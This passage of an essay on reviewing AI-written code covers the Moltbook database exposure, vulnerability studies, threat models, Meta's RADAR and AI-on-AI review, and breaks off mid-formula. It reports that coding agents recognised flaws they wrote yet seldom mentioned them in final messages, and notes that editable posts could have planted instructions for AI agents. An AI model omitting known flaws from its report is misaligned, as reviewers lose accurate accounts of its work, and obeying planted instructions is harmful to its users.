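Agents can also help people recover lost knowledge, and 54% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used them to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies. An agent can often work out what a piece of code does, but it will have more trouble working out why the team chose that design if nobody wrote the reason down.

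Teams also don't need to understand every part of a system equally well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, thinks a quick look is enough for code that just fetches data and outputs it in a standard format. But if the core of an application becomes a black box, developers can no longer reason about it confidently, and planning new features gets harder.

One way to look for gaps in understanding is to ask a service's maintainers to explain it. An essay published by O'Reilly suggests that a team's comprehension has slipped if no engineer can explain the data flow in ten minutes. The time limit is only a rule of thumb, but the test fits Naur's idea of a theory because it requires an explanation and only one engineer has to give it.

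Storey suggests that teams could require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. This would prevent many of the gaps in understanding, but a team could then ship only as much code as its members had time to understand. A firm that bought agents to double its output would find this limit hard to accept.

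## Security holes that a review of changed lines does not reveal

A developer can understand every line of a change and still approve a serious security hole, because the hole may come from a missing check. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched without such a check, and at the end of January 2026 anyone on the internet could read its users' private messages and rewrite their posts.

### Moltbook's open database

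Moltbook's founder supplied a vision of the technical architecture and AI built the site. "I didn't write a single line of code", the founder wrote on X. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes had full access to its database.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a database hosting service that can let code in a visitor's browser query the database directly. In the online shop, the browser sends its request to the shop's own server, which controls what the visitor may see. If browsers can query the database directly, the database has to control this itself. Supabase does so with row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. With suitable rules, a stranger who requests the table of private messages gets an error or an empty list. Moltbook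 had no such rules, so strangers had the same access to its database as administrators.

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. They included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and login tokens that would have let a stranger take over any of 1.5 million agent accounts. Some of the conversations contained keys to other services, such as OpenAI's. Strangers could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of the AI agents that read the posts.

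The report does not say whether anyone reviewed the code before launch, and the founder's statement covers only who wrote it, so the incident is not evidence that a reviewer missed the fault. It does show how easy the fault is to overlook, even for people who know what to look for. Wiz reported the missing rules at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, at 23:29, closed three tables, and a second closed four more. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts. After a third fix stopped that, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held the addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. The last fix came at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Wiz traces all of these holes to a single configuration setting.

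The same kind of fault had appeared a year earlier in websites built with Lovable, a service that generates applications from written descriptions. It let strangers read or write arbitrary database tables on the affected sites. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Many of those customers can't program, so they would struggle to notice a missing database rule.

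### Why no changed line looks wrong

Suppose an agent adds private messages to a site like Moltbook. The diff creates a table, saves new messages to it and fetches a user's messages when they open their inbox. The developer logs in, sends a message and sees it arrive. Every test passes because the application never fetches anyone else's messages. The fault appears only when a stranger bypasses the inbox page, queries the table directly and can read other users' messages.

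The code that Moltbook sent to browsers included a database key that Supabase designed to be public. Wiz notes that the key is safe to expose when row-level security is properly configured. Because it looks like a leaked password, the key might well have caught a reviewer's eye, and the reviewer could have spent the whole review on it without asking about the row-level security rules.

To find the real fault, the reviewer needs something to compare the code with, such as a written rule that only the sender and recipient may read a message. They can then check what enforces that rule, and at Moltbook nothing enforced it.

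A diff can look like a security improvement when it leaves other code unprotected. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an application in which an agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new group of web addresses, but not to 11 older request handlers. The diff would show the new check but not the 11 handlers that lacked it.

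Wiz suggests that AI tools turn on row-level security by default when they generate a Supabase database. This would help reviewers as well as users, because a table with row-level security but no rules blocks ordinary visitors. The agent would have to write a rule to let them in, and the reviewer would see that rule in the diff.

### Measured rates, with and without a human comparison

Deng and colleagues studied vibe coding, in which people describe an application to an agent and rely on it for nearly all the code. They searched GitHub for applications that Claude Code or Lovable had started from scratch and in which AI had made at least 90% of the commits and written at least 90% of the lines. They randomly sampled 200 of the 984 such web applications that were live on the internet. Two AI agents each audited every sampled application using two different sets of security instructions. Two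 of the researchers then reviewed every remaining candidate flaw and kept only those that both considered exploitable.

The applications contained 1,186 confirmed flaws, and 91% of the applications had at least one. The most common category, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may do what. About two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity.

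The researchers also worked out how each flaw arose. In 55% of cases, the code broke what they call a hidden security rule, meaning a requirement the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. In another 9%, as with the 11 forgotten handlers, a protection existed in one place but was missing in another. Together these categories cover about 65% of the flaws, a rough upper limit on the share that a reviewer had little chance of spotting in the diff. The true share is lower because an experienced reviewer would recognise some broken rules in the changed lines, such as unsanitised outside text being written into a web page. Other flaws were plainly visible, such as a login route that skipped the password check and had a comment saying to add it later.

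Deng and colleagues had no comparable sample of human-written applications, so the 91% doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Half of the applications in their wider collection went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, which probably left little time for review.

Two studies compare agents with people, and their results conflict. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to July 2025 and came from public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Much of the gap came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. The agents also differed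 widely. Cursor's rate was 1.6% and Claude Code's was 9.5%, although the typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human one.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied coding sessions recorded up to September 2026 by developers who had agreed to share them. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 Semgrep findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people and 0.15 for mixed ones.

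That fourfold gap may overstate the difference. The overall rate was 0.13, which implies that agent-written commits contributed only a few per cent of all added lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. The other groups therefore probably include some very large commits. If those contain imported or machine-generated files, the human rate per line would be misleadingly low.

The studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted pull requests with any suspicious pattern, in established projects where people may give agents small, well-defined tasks. Baumann and colleagues counted findings per line among early adopters, many of whom let the agent write everything.

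Other work on agent pull requests is mixed too. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of "silent" agent pull requests, which nobody had commented on, left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. But *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related agent pull requests and found that they repeatedly introduced new weaknesses, including injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command.

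Pattern searches are best at finding dangerous code that is present. They would be unlikely to flag missing access rules, like those on Moltbook's message table. The dispute over whether agents or people write safer code is therefore mostly about flaws that a reviewer could see in the diff. There is no good comparison yet of how often agents and people leave out access rules.

### Flaws that agents recognise but do not report

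Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. They took 20 known memory errors in real C and C++ projects, deleted the code around each one, and asked agents to write it again from a description. They did this with two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't.

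All five agents produced secure results less often when the neighbouring code lacked the check. The share fell by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap. Reviewers can miss a copied flaw because they often judge new code by whether it resembles the old.

The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time, but they had rarely mentioned it in their final messages after completing the task. Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never had. A reviewer who relies on the agent's final message will therefore usually get no warning, although asking the agent directly may produce one.

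Asking the agent to check its work as part of the original task seems to help much less. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They tried each version of the request three times.

| What the agent received | All flaws reproduced | Hidden-rule flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
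| Short request | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Short request plus "review your changes" | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Short request plus "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Short request plus a file of security guidance | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Instructing the agent to review the code made no difference to flaws that broke rules it didn't know. An agent can't check whether the right people have access to a table if it doesn't know who should be able to read it. The memory errors in the other experiment were easier to check for because that code was wrong regardless of who the users were.

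The last row is a warning for experienced developers. Deng and colleagues think the detailed requests made agents follow the wording more literally and use less of their own judgement. A detailed specification that omits the access rules could therefore be worse than a vague one. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, reproduced 26.2% of the flaws, about the same as the mid-range model used for the table.

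### A threat model stored with the code

A threat model can state what the reviewer of Moltbook's message table would have needed to know. *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a guide from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, recommends updating the threat model before merging any major change. The developer checks whether the change adds a component, a new kind of user, a new zone of trust, or a connection between zones. For each new connection, they record who can use it and what controls protect it.

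The entry for Moltbook's messages would have listed a connection from the public internet to a table of private data, with the space for the control left empty. A reviewer can notice that empty space much more easily than a line missing from a diff.

Teams increasingly have an agent draft the threat model. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) advises keeping a THREAT_MODEL.md file in the codebase. A model drafts it from the code, the documentation and past vulnerabilities, then interviews someone who knows the system. Anthropic calls the interview optional, but it is probably the most important step for finding missing rules, because a draft based only on the code describes what the system does, which may differ from what it should do. At Moltbook, such a draft might have recorded that anyone could read the messages without identifying this as a flaw.

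Apache Magpie, an open-source project, labels each claim in its threat model as taken from the project's documents, stated on the record by a maintainer, assumed, or inferred from the code. The project does not let anyone use an inference to dismiss a vulnerability report. GitLab also has an agent help draft its threat models, which its security team reviews, according to GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*. But GitLab stores the threat models in a separate repository, so a person reviewing a code change won't see the threat model update in the same diff.

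Threat model files are still uncommon. *Not a security issue* (2026), a blog post, reports finding about 500 repositories with one, under many different names. The post also describes using AI tools to scan curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The tools read curl's written policy on what counts as a vulnerability and downgraded the findings it excluded, including a crash that could only happen if the user ran a command crafted by the attacker. This saved a person from sorting through those findings. A mistaken exclusion would hide a real hole in the same way, so changes to the policy need at least as much review as changes to the code.

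A threat model also goes out of date if developers don't recognise that a change affects it. There is little evidence that threat models help. Trail of Bits gives no figures. Anthropic quotes one security team that found 90% of an AI model's findings exploitable when the threat model was well defined, and describes another whose developers dismissed 40% of findings because they didn't fit the project's threat model. These are the teams' own accounts of how well a scanner performed, and they don't measure whether a human reviewer catches more holes with a threat model than without one.

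### A list of what a change exposes

The questions from Trail of Bits depend on a developer answering them properly. A program could answer some of them by comparing the code before and after a change, and then list any new endpoints (addresses at which an application accepts requests), permissions, outside libraries and flows of data. For example, if an agent adds a returns service for partner companies to the online shop, the reviewer might see this beside the diff:

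| Endpoint | Who can reach it | Check on the caller | New in this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner returns | Anyone on the internet | Access key | Yes |
| Product catalogue | Anyone on the internet | None | No |
| Order export | Anyone on the internet | None | No |

The second and third rows appear only because this list covers the whole application. A list limited to the change would contain only the first row, and would have the same weakness as the diff in the case of the 11 forgotten handlers. A full list would be long for a large system, so a tool might show only the unprotected endpoints in the area that the change touches.

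The list does not show which of the two empty checks is a mistake. Strangers should be able to see a shop's catalogue but not its orders, and only a person or a threat model can supply that distinction. The list can also miss rules outside the code. If a developer sets a database's access rules on the provider's website, a tool that reads only the repository cannot detect whether they exist.

ZeroPath's *Automated Threat Modeling* advertises a product that maps an application's entry points and evaluates every pull request against the application's threat model. It supports the product with a customer's endorsement, which is weak evidence that reviewers find more holes. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same pull requests, some missing a security check, and show only one group the list of entry points.

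### Security scanning by a second model

A general AI code reviewer comments on a change and looks for bugs of any kind. An AI security scanner searches the codebase for vulnerabilities, and may try to confirm a flaw by exploiting it in an isolated copy of the system.

OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, starts by drafting a threat model. The example in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* takes a few sentences to describe what the application accepts from outside, which internal services it relies on and where to look first. Users can correct the draft on OpenAI's website. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the scanner then looks for flaws, tries to reproduce them and proposes fixes for people to review.

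OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that in 30 days of testing, the scanner covered 1.2 million commits and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws. False alarms fell by more than half during the trial period. The announcement does not estimate how many flaws the scanner missed, so a clean result is hard to interpret. According to OpenAI, the scanner reviews commits after they have merged, so its findings can lead to a quick repair but don't help the person deciding whether to approve the change.

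The best available estimate of missed flaws comes from the audits by Deng and colleagues. The same process found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application made insecure on purpose for practice. Two outside researchers also reviewed 20 of the real applications without seeing the results, and found nothing that the audits had missed. These results are encouraging, but each application received four audits from two different models, which took roughly 14 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 39 minutes of computing. A single scan would probably miss more, and a team that merges dozens of changes a day may not want to pay for four.

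The audits also produced many false alarms. After the researchers merged duplicate reports, 44% of the remaining candidates were not exploitable flaws. Anthropic recommends having a second agent try to disprove each finding without seeing the first agent's reasoning, so that it doesn't simply agree. Across the teams Anthropic worked with, this roughly halved the number of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw reduced false alarms almost to zero. These figures are also the teams' own estimates.

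A scanner that only reads code might still miss a hole like Moltbook's if the database rules are not in the repository. Wiz found the hole by testing the live site. One team that Anthropic describes gave its scanning agent tools to send requests to a running application, and nearly all of the resulting findings were real.

Scanning makes security holes much easier to find but helps less with fixing them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of only 97 that the projects had patched. Each patch adds another change that someone who knows the code has to review.

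## Sorting changes by risk at Meta and Anthropic

Firms can shorten the queue for those reviewers by deciding which changes need human review. Meta has automated this decision. Anthropic lets an AI reviewer handle changes to the less critical parts of its coding agent, Claude Code.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how code at Meta arrived faster than people could read it. In one year, the average number of lines in a change rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply roughly 3.1 times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51), though the two averages may not cover exactly the same changes. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to coding agents. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

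### How RADAR decides

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) runs each change through a series of checks. Changes that pass every check can merge without waiting for a human reviewer, and the rest go to a person as before.

RADAR first classifies each change by who or what submitted it. Automated changes come mainly from two tools, CodemodService and RACER. CodemodService makes the same kind of edit in many places, using either a fixed script or an AI model. RACER is a coding agent that follows runbooks, which are stored prompts for jobs such as deleting code that no longer runs. About 3,000 RACER changes merge each week, 59% of them without human revisions. RADAR counts all non-automated changes as human-authored, even if the person used AI to write them.

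RADAR then applies eligibility rules. Open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law and anything that already requires extra review go to human reviewers. A RACER runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to a team that responds when the service breaks.

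Next, a machine-learning model gives the change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR compares this score with a threshold that depends on the change's source.

| Source of the change | Default score threshold | Does an AI reviewer read it? | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None | No | None for each change, since Meta approves the script once |
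| AI-written bulk edit | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| RACER, ordinary runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | None |
| RACER, runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | None |
| Human author | Safest 5% | Yes | After merging, or none if it meets stricter criteria |

Human authors face the strictest threshold, probably because a runbook does one narrow job and has a record that Meta can check, whereas a person's next change could do anything. Organisations within Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly filters them, which leaves the AI reviewer as the main check.

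The AI reviewer reads the code itself and checks whether each part of the change fits a safe category, such as new tests, formatting or refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does). It also looks for risks such as logic errors, security holes and substantial structural changes, and any sign of one sends the change to a person. It can approve a change only if every part fits a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The confidence score appears to be the model's own rating, so it is useful only if changes rated 8 are safer than changes rated 6.

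The change must also pass automated tests and other fixed checks. An automated change then merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author can merge immediately and get a review afterwards, or skip the review if the change meets the stricter criteria. RADAR sorts changes after the code is written, whereas some teams choose the depth of review before work starts.

### What the score lets through

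As an example of the Diff Risk Score's performance, Adams and colleagues say it could flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the score would flag 1,000 changes, including 6 of those 10. To find the other 4 among the 9,000 unflagged changes, people would have to read an average of 2,250 changes for each one they found.

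RADAR is usually more cautious than this, because at most the safest half of changes pass the risk score, and the AI reviewer and tests may catch some of the bad ones that remain. But the example shows why changes rated low risk still carry some risk at a company that merges this much code.

### Safer changes or better review

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it merged were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

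These figures can't show whether the AI reviewer is as good as a person, because RADAR selected the changes for looking safe, and such changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In the example above, the flagged changes cause 6 incidents per 1,000 and the unflagged ones cause 0.44, a 13-fold difference before any review. RADAR uses stricter thresholds and several other filters, so selection might account for most of the fiftyfold gap.

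RADAR's rates also look slightly better than they should because they are calculated per reviewed change, and a change that never merged can't be reverted. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 62% of changes that RADAR merged itself, its rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times higher. That would still be a good record, with roughly half the revert rate and a thirtieth of the incident rate of other changes, assuming nearly all of those merged.

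A footnote in the paper may be better evidence than the rates. It is ambiguously worded, but seems to mean that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, the experts were judging after the fact and presumably worked for Meta.

Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes and that safety did not suffer. They don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so it is hard to tell how the wider threshold affected approvals or safety.

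A fairer test would be to send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and merge the rest automatically. If the reviewers asked for hardly any corrections, Meta would have good reason to trust the sorting.

The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The reported 35% cut in median review time is possible, but selection may also affect it, because simple changes would probably have moved quickly through human review too.

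### Architecture that shifts a little at a time

RADAR may miss gradual shifts in a system's architecture because it scores changes one at a time, and many small changes that each look harmless can add up to a different structure. Adams and colleagues did not measure RADAR's effect on architecture.

Suppose an agent has a runbook for removing duplicated code from an online shop. It finds similar code for formatting prices in the catalogue, the basket and the refund system, and replaces each copy with a call to one shared helper. Each change leaves the shop's behaviour the same, so the AI reviewer can classify it as safe refactoring. After 300 such changes, dozens of formerly independent parts rely on the helper, and nobody can safely alter it without checking all of them. If the agent had proposed all of this as one change, the AI reviewer would probably have flagged it as a substantial structural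 change and sent it to a person.

The risk score is unlikely to help, because it is mainly meant to predict production incidents. The 60-day check on runbooks counts incidents, reverts and rejections, so it would probably also miss a dependency that breaks nothing today.

All this is inference from the design, and one could reasonably argue the opposite. A runbook shows the pattern that hundreds of changes will follow, so reading it may reveal more about the architecture than reading the changes one by one. Meta already approves fixed scripts instead of each edit they make. It could oversee structure the same way by having an architect approve each runbook, but the entry requirements the paper lists for runbooks concern their safety record.

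Automatic merging also gives developers fewer chances to learn from each other's changes. Adams and colleagues analysed this trade-off and consider it favourable for now, because RADAR handles different kinds of changes from those people usually review. They warn that the trade-off could become less favourable as RADAR covers more of the changes people usually review.

### Core code and outer layers at Anthropic

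Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts changes largely by which part of the product they touch. The most important areas have code owners, who must approve any pull request that touches those areas, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), a July interview with team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. One such area is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. Wu said code owners manually review all the most critical changes to the core, but AI review increasingly handles changes to the "outer layers" by itself.

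The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch every issue in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it, updates the AI reviewer to catch the problem, and adds the pull requests to a set of tests for future versions. It also runs these tests on each new model before switching to it.

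This arrangement probably gives people a better view of the core than RADAR would. An owner who sees every critical change can notice that a series of small ones is making the design worse. But this benefit depends on which code the team treats as core. If the online shop treated its database layer as core and its product pages as an outer layer, a change that made the catalogue's controller query the database directly would touch only outer code, so the owner of the database layer would never see it.

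Wu's statement that AI review was catching "100% of the issues" in some files also calls for caution, because the team can only count issues that somebody found. If the human and AI reviewers both missed a flaw, it would not count against the AI unless it later caused an incident, which new dependencies rarely do.

Anthropic sells a version of its AI reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and many pull requests were getting only a skim. After the company introduced the reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. More changes therefore got detailed feedback, but Anthropic does not define "substantive" or report how many comments prevented a real problem. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is a good sign but does not measure what the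 reviewer missed.

The reviewer sends several agents to look for bugs, then checks their findings to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50.

A small change can still be dangerous. One routine-looking line would have broken authentication, the check on who is using a service, and the engineer said they would not have noticed. In another project, the AI reviewer looked at code next to the change and found an old bug that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. A vendor chose to publish these examples, but they show that an AI reviewer can look beyond the changed lines.

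At the product's launch, Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". By July the Claude Code team had gone further with the outer layers, and Wu said it was trying to remove the need for people in the loop.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

A firm could also sort changes by the author's seniority, as news reports in March 2026 suggested Amazon was doing. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The report followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. An internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of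 incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the outages.

Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The rule therefore should not count as an example of Amazon's practice. Both accounts could be true if a manager proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, but that is a guess. A different measure is better documented. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" when releasing changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. This is closer to Anthropic's protection of core code than to a rule about junior staff. After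 an earlier disruption to one of its cloud services, Amazon also said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", according to The Stack, which noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer.

A seniority rule would probably make the wait for review longer, as a similar rule seems to have done for the junior engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed. It also would not have prevented the wiki incident if, as Amazon says, no AI-written code was involved.

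### When one model checks another

RADAR and Anthropic's system both depend on an AI reviewer, and AI increasingly writes the code under review. Wu told Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in Slack, now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. The LeadDev survey suggests that many firms have agents review their own code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI tools were the only recorded reviewers of 57.63% of reviewed agent pull requests, while people were the only reviewers of 8.08%. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that by early 2026 only about 14% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. The studies probably sampled different projects and counted reviews differently, and people can inspect code without leaving a comment.

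The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Agreement between two models could mean that both are right or that both have made the same error, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

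Those results come mostly from questions with fixed answers. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and then the same model or the other one could correct them without running them. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

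| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three others, for no net gain. Codex fixed 21 of its own failing programs and broke six working ones, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. Claude reviewed Codex's programs better than Codex did, but Claude was also the better programmer. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. A reviewer's ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the writer.

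Song's experiment does not separate the two either. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this pairing was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may simply have been a stronger reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also does not show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

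Teams that use the same model to write and review code should at least start the review in a new session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output in the same conversation.

Newer models still approve many bad changes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. They classed 55 of the fixes as wrong, nearly all because they passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes at every effort setting. All three models also accepted three extra fixes at every setting (27 approvals out of 27). Two of those fixes were wrong by the study's final labels. Shared blind spots could explain this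 pattern, although the models all came from one developer.

Some of the approvals counted as failures may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The reviewers also rejected few correct fixes. If one in six incoming fixes is wrong, review by Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort would raise the share of correct ones from 83.3% to 90.9%, which makes it useful as a filter but weak as a final check.

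It is unclear how often a model reviews its own code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records show which product wrote or reviewed a change but rarely which model. The paper suggests planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model or an independent one.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. In most projects, decisions became faster after AI agents joined the reviews, but quality did not improve. The study measured quality by warning signs in the review process. Reliance on a single reviewer for at least half of an author's pull requests rose most, appearing in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving AI agents. A tool that automatically reviews everything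 will trigger this warning whether or not it misses bugs, so the study offers only indirect support for the blind-spot objection.

More worryingly, the paper reports that when an agent started a review or several agents joined one, the agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. A person who relies on the AI's summary may miss the same problems the AI missed, even though the record shows a human review.

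*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that human review provides no real assurance, because people reading a diff struggle to catch the errors in AI-written code. This is plausible for subtle bugs, such as the one-line authentication fault at Anthropic. But people also raise problems that AI tools miss. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests, then checked whether comments from AI tools led a coding agent to make the same corrections. Four tools each succeeded on 20% to 32% of the tests, and on 41.5% together. In a small sample, 77 of 92 comments from the tools were still useful, so people and AI tools seem to notice different things.

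That gap depends heavily on the test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites another benchmark in which the best tool found 73% to 77% of the problems. But in the paper's own test, on changes to context files, three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. They did slightly better at spotting outdated instructions, which they could check against the code, but mostly missed concerns that depended on developers' background knowledge. An AI reviewer is therefore unlikely to enforce the shop's ban on database queries in controllers if nobody has written it down.

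## Architectural rules enforced by tools: OpenAI's agent-written codebase and a test in Python

A written rule protects a system only if a reviewer remembers it and notices when a change breaks it. Some architectural rules are precise enough for a linter to check on every change instead. OpenAI relied on such checks for a product with about a million lines of code, all written by agents, and its engineers did not have to review each change before it merged.

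### How often agents break structural rules

Agents mostly follow structural instructions, but their programs work less well when they do. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server for the same blogging site in 80 tasks with different requirements. The simplest tasks specified only a web framework. The strictest also required four layers of code, a particular database and a particular library for accessing the data. The researchers ran the same 291 behavioural checks on every server.

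Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the checks in the simplest tasks. In the strictest tasks, the share they passed was 30 percentage points lower on average. Requiring the four layers alone lowered it by about 9 points, and prescribing a database lowered it by 14 to 19.

Among runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke one of those requirements. Most failures were logic errors, especially wrong database queries and misuse of database libraries. Good tests would catch many of these errors without a reviewer.

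However, the check on layers was lenient. It required at least three of the four layers and flagged any lower layer that imported from a higher one, but it did not flag a higher layer that skipped the one below it. The code that handles web requests could therefore pass even if it called the data-access code directly, which the instructions forbade. That is much like the shortcut in the shop's catalogue, so the 0.7% may be too low for that kind of violation. The models in the experiment all came out by early 2026, so they are well behind current ones.

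*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents must build on their own design decisions. An agent writes a small program, then extends it over several stages as new requirements arrive. Each stage starts a fresh session, so the agent has only the existing code and the new specification. The specification describes what the program should do and leaves its internal structure to the agent.

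The researchers measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. They first give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

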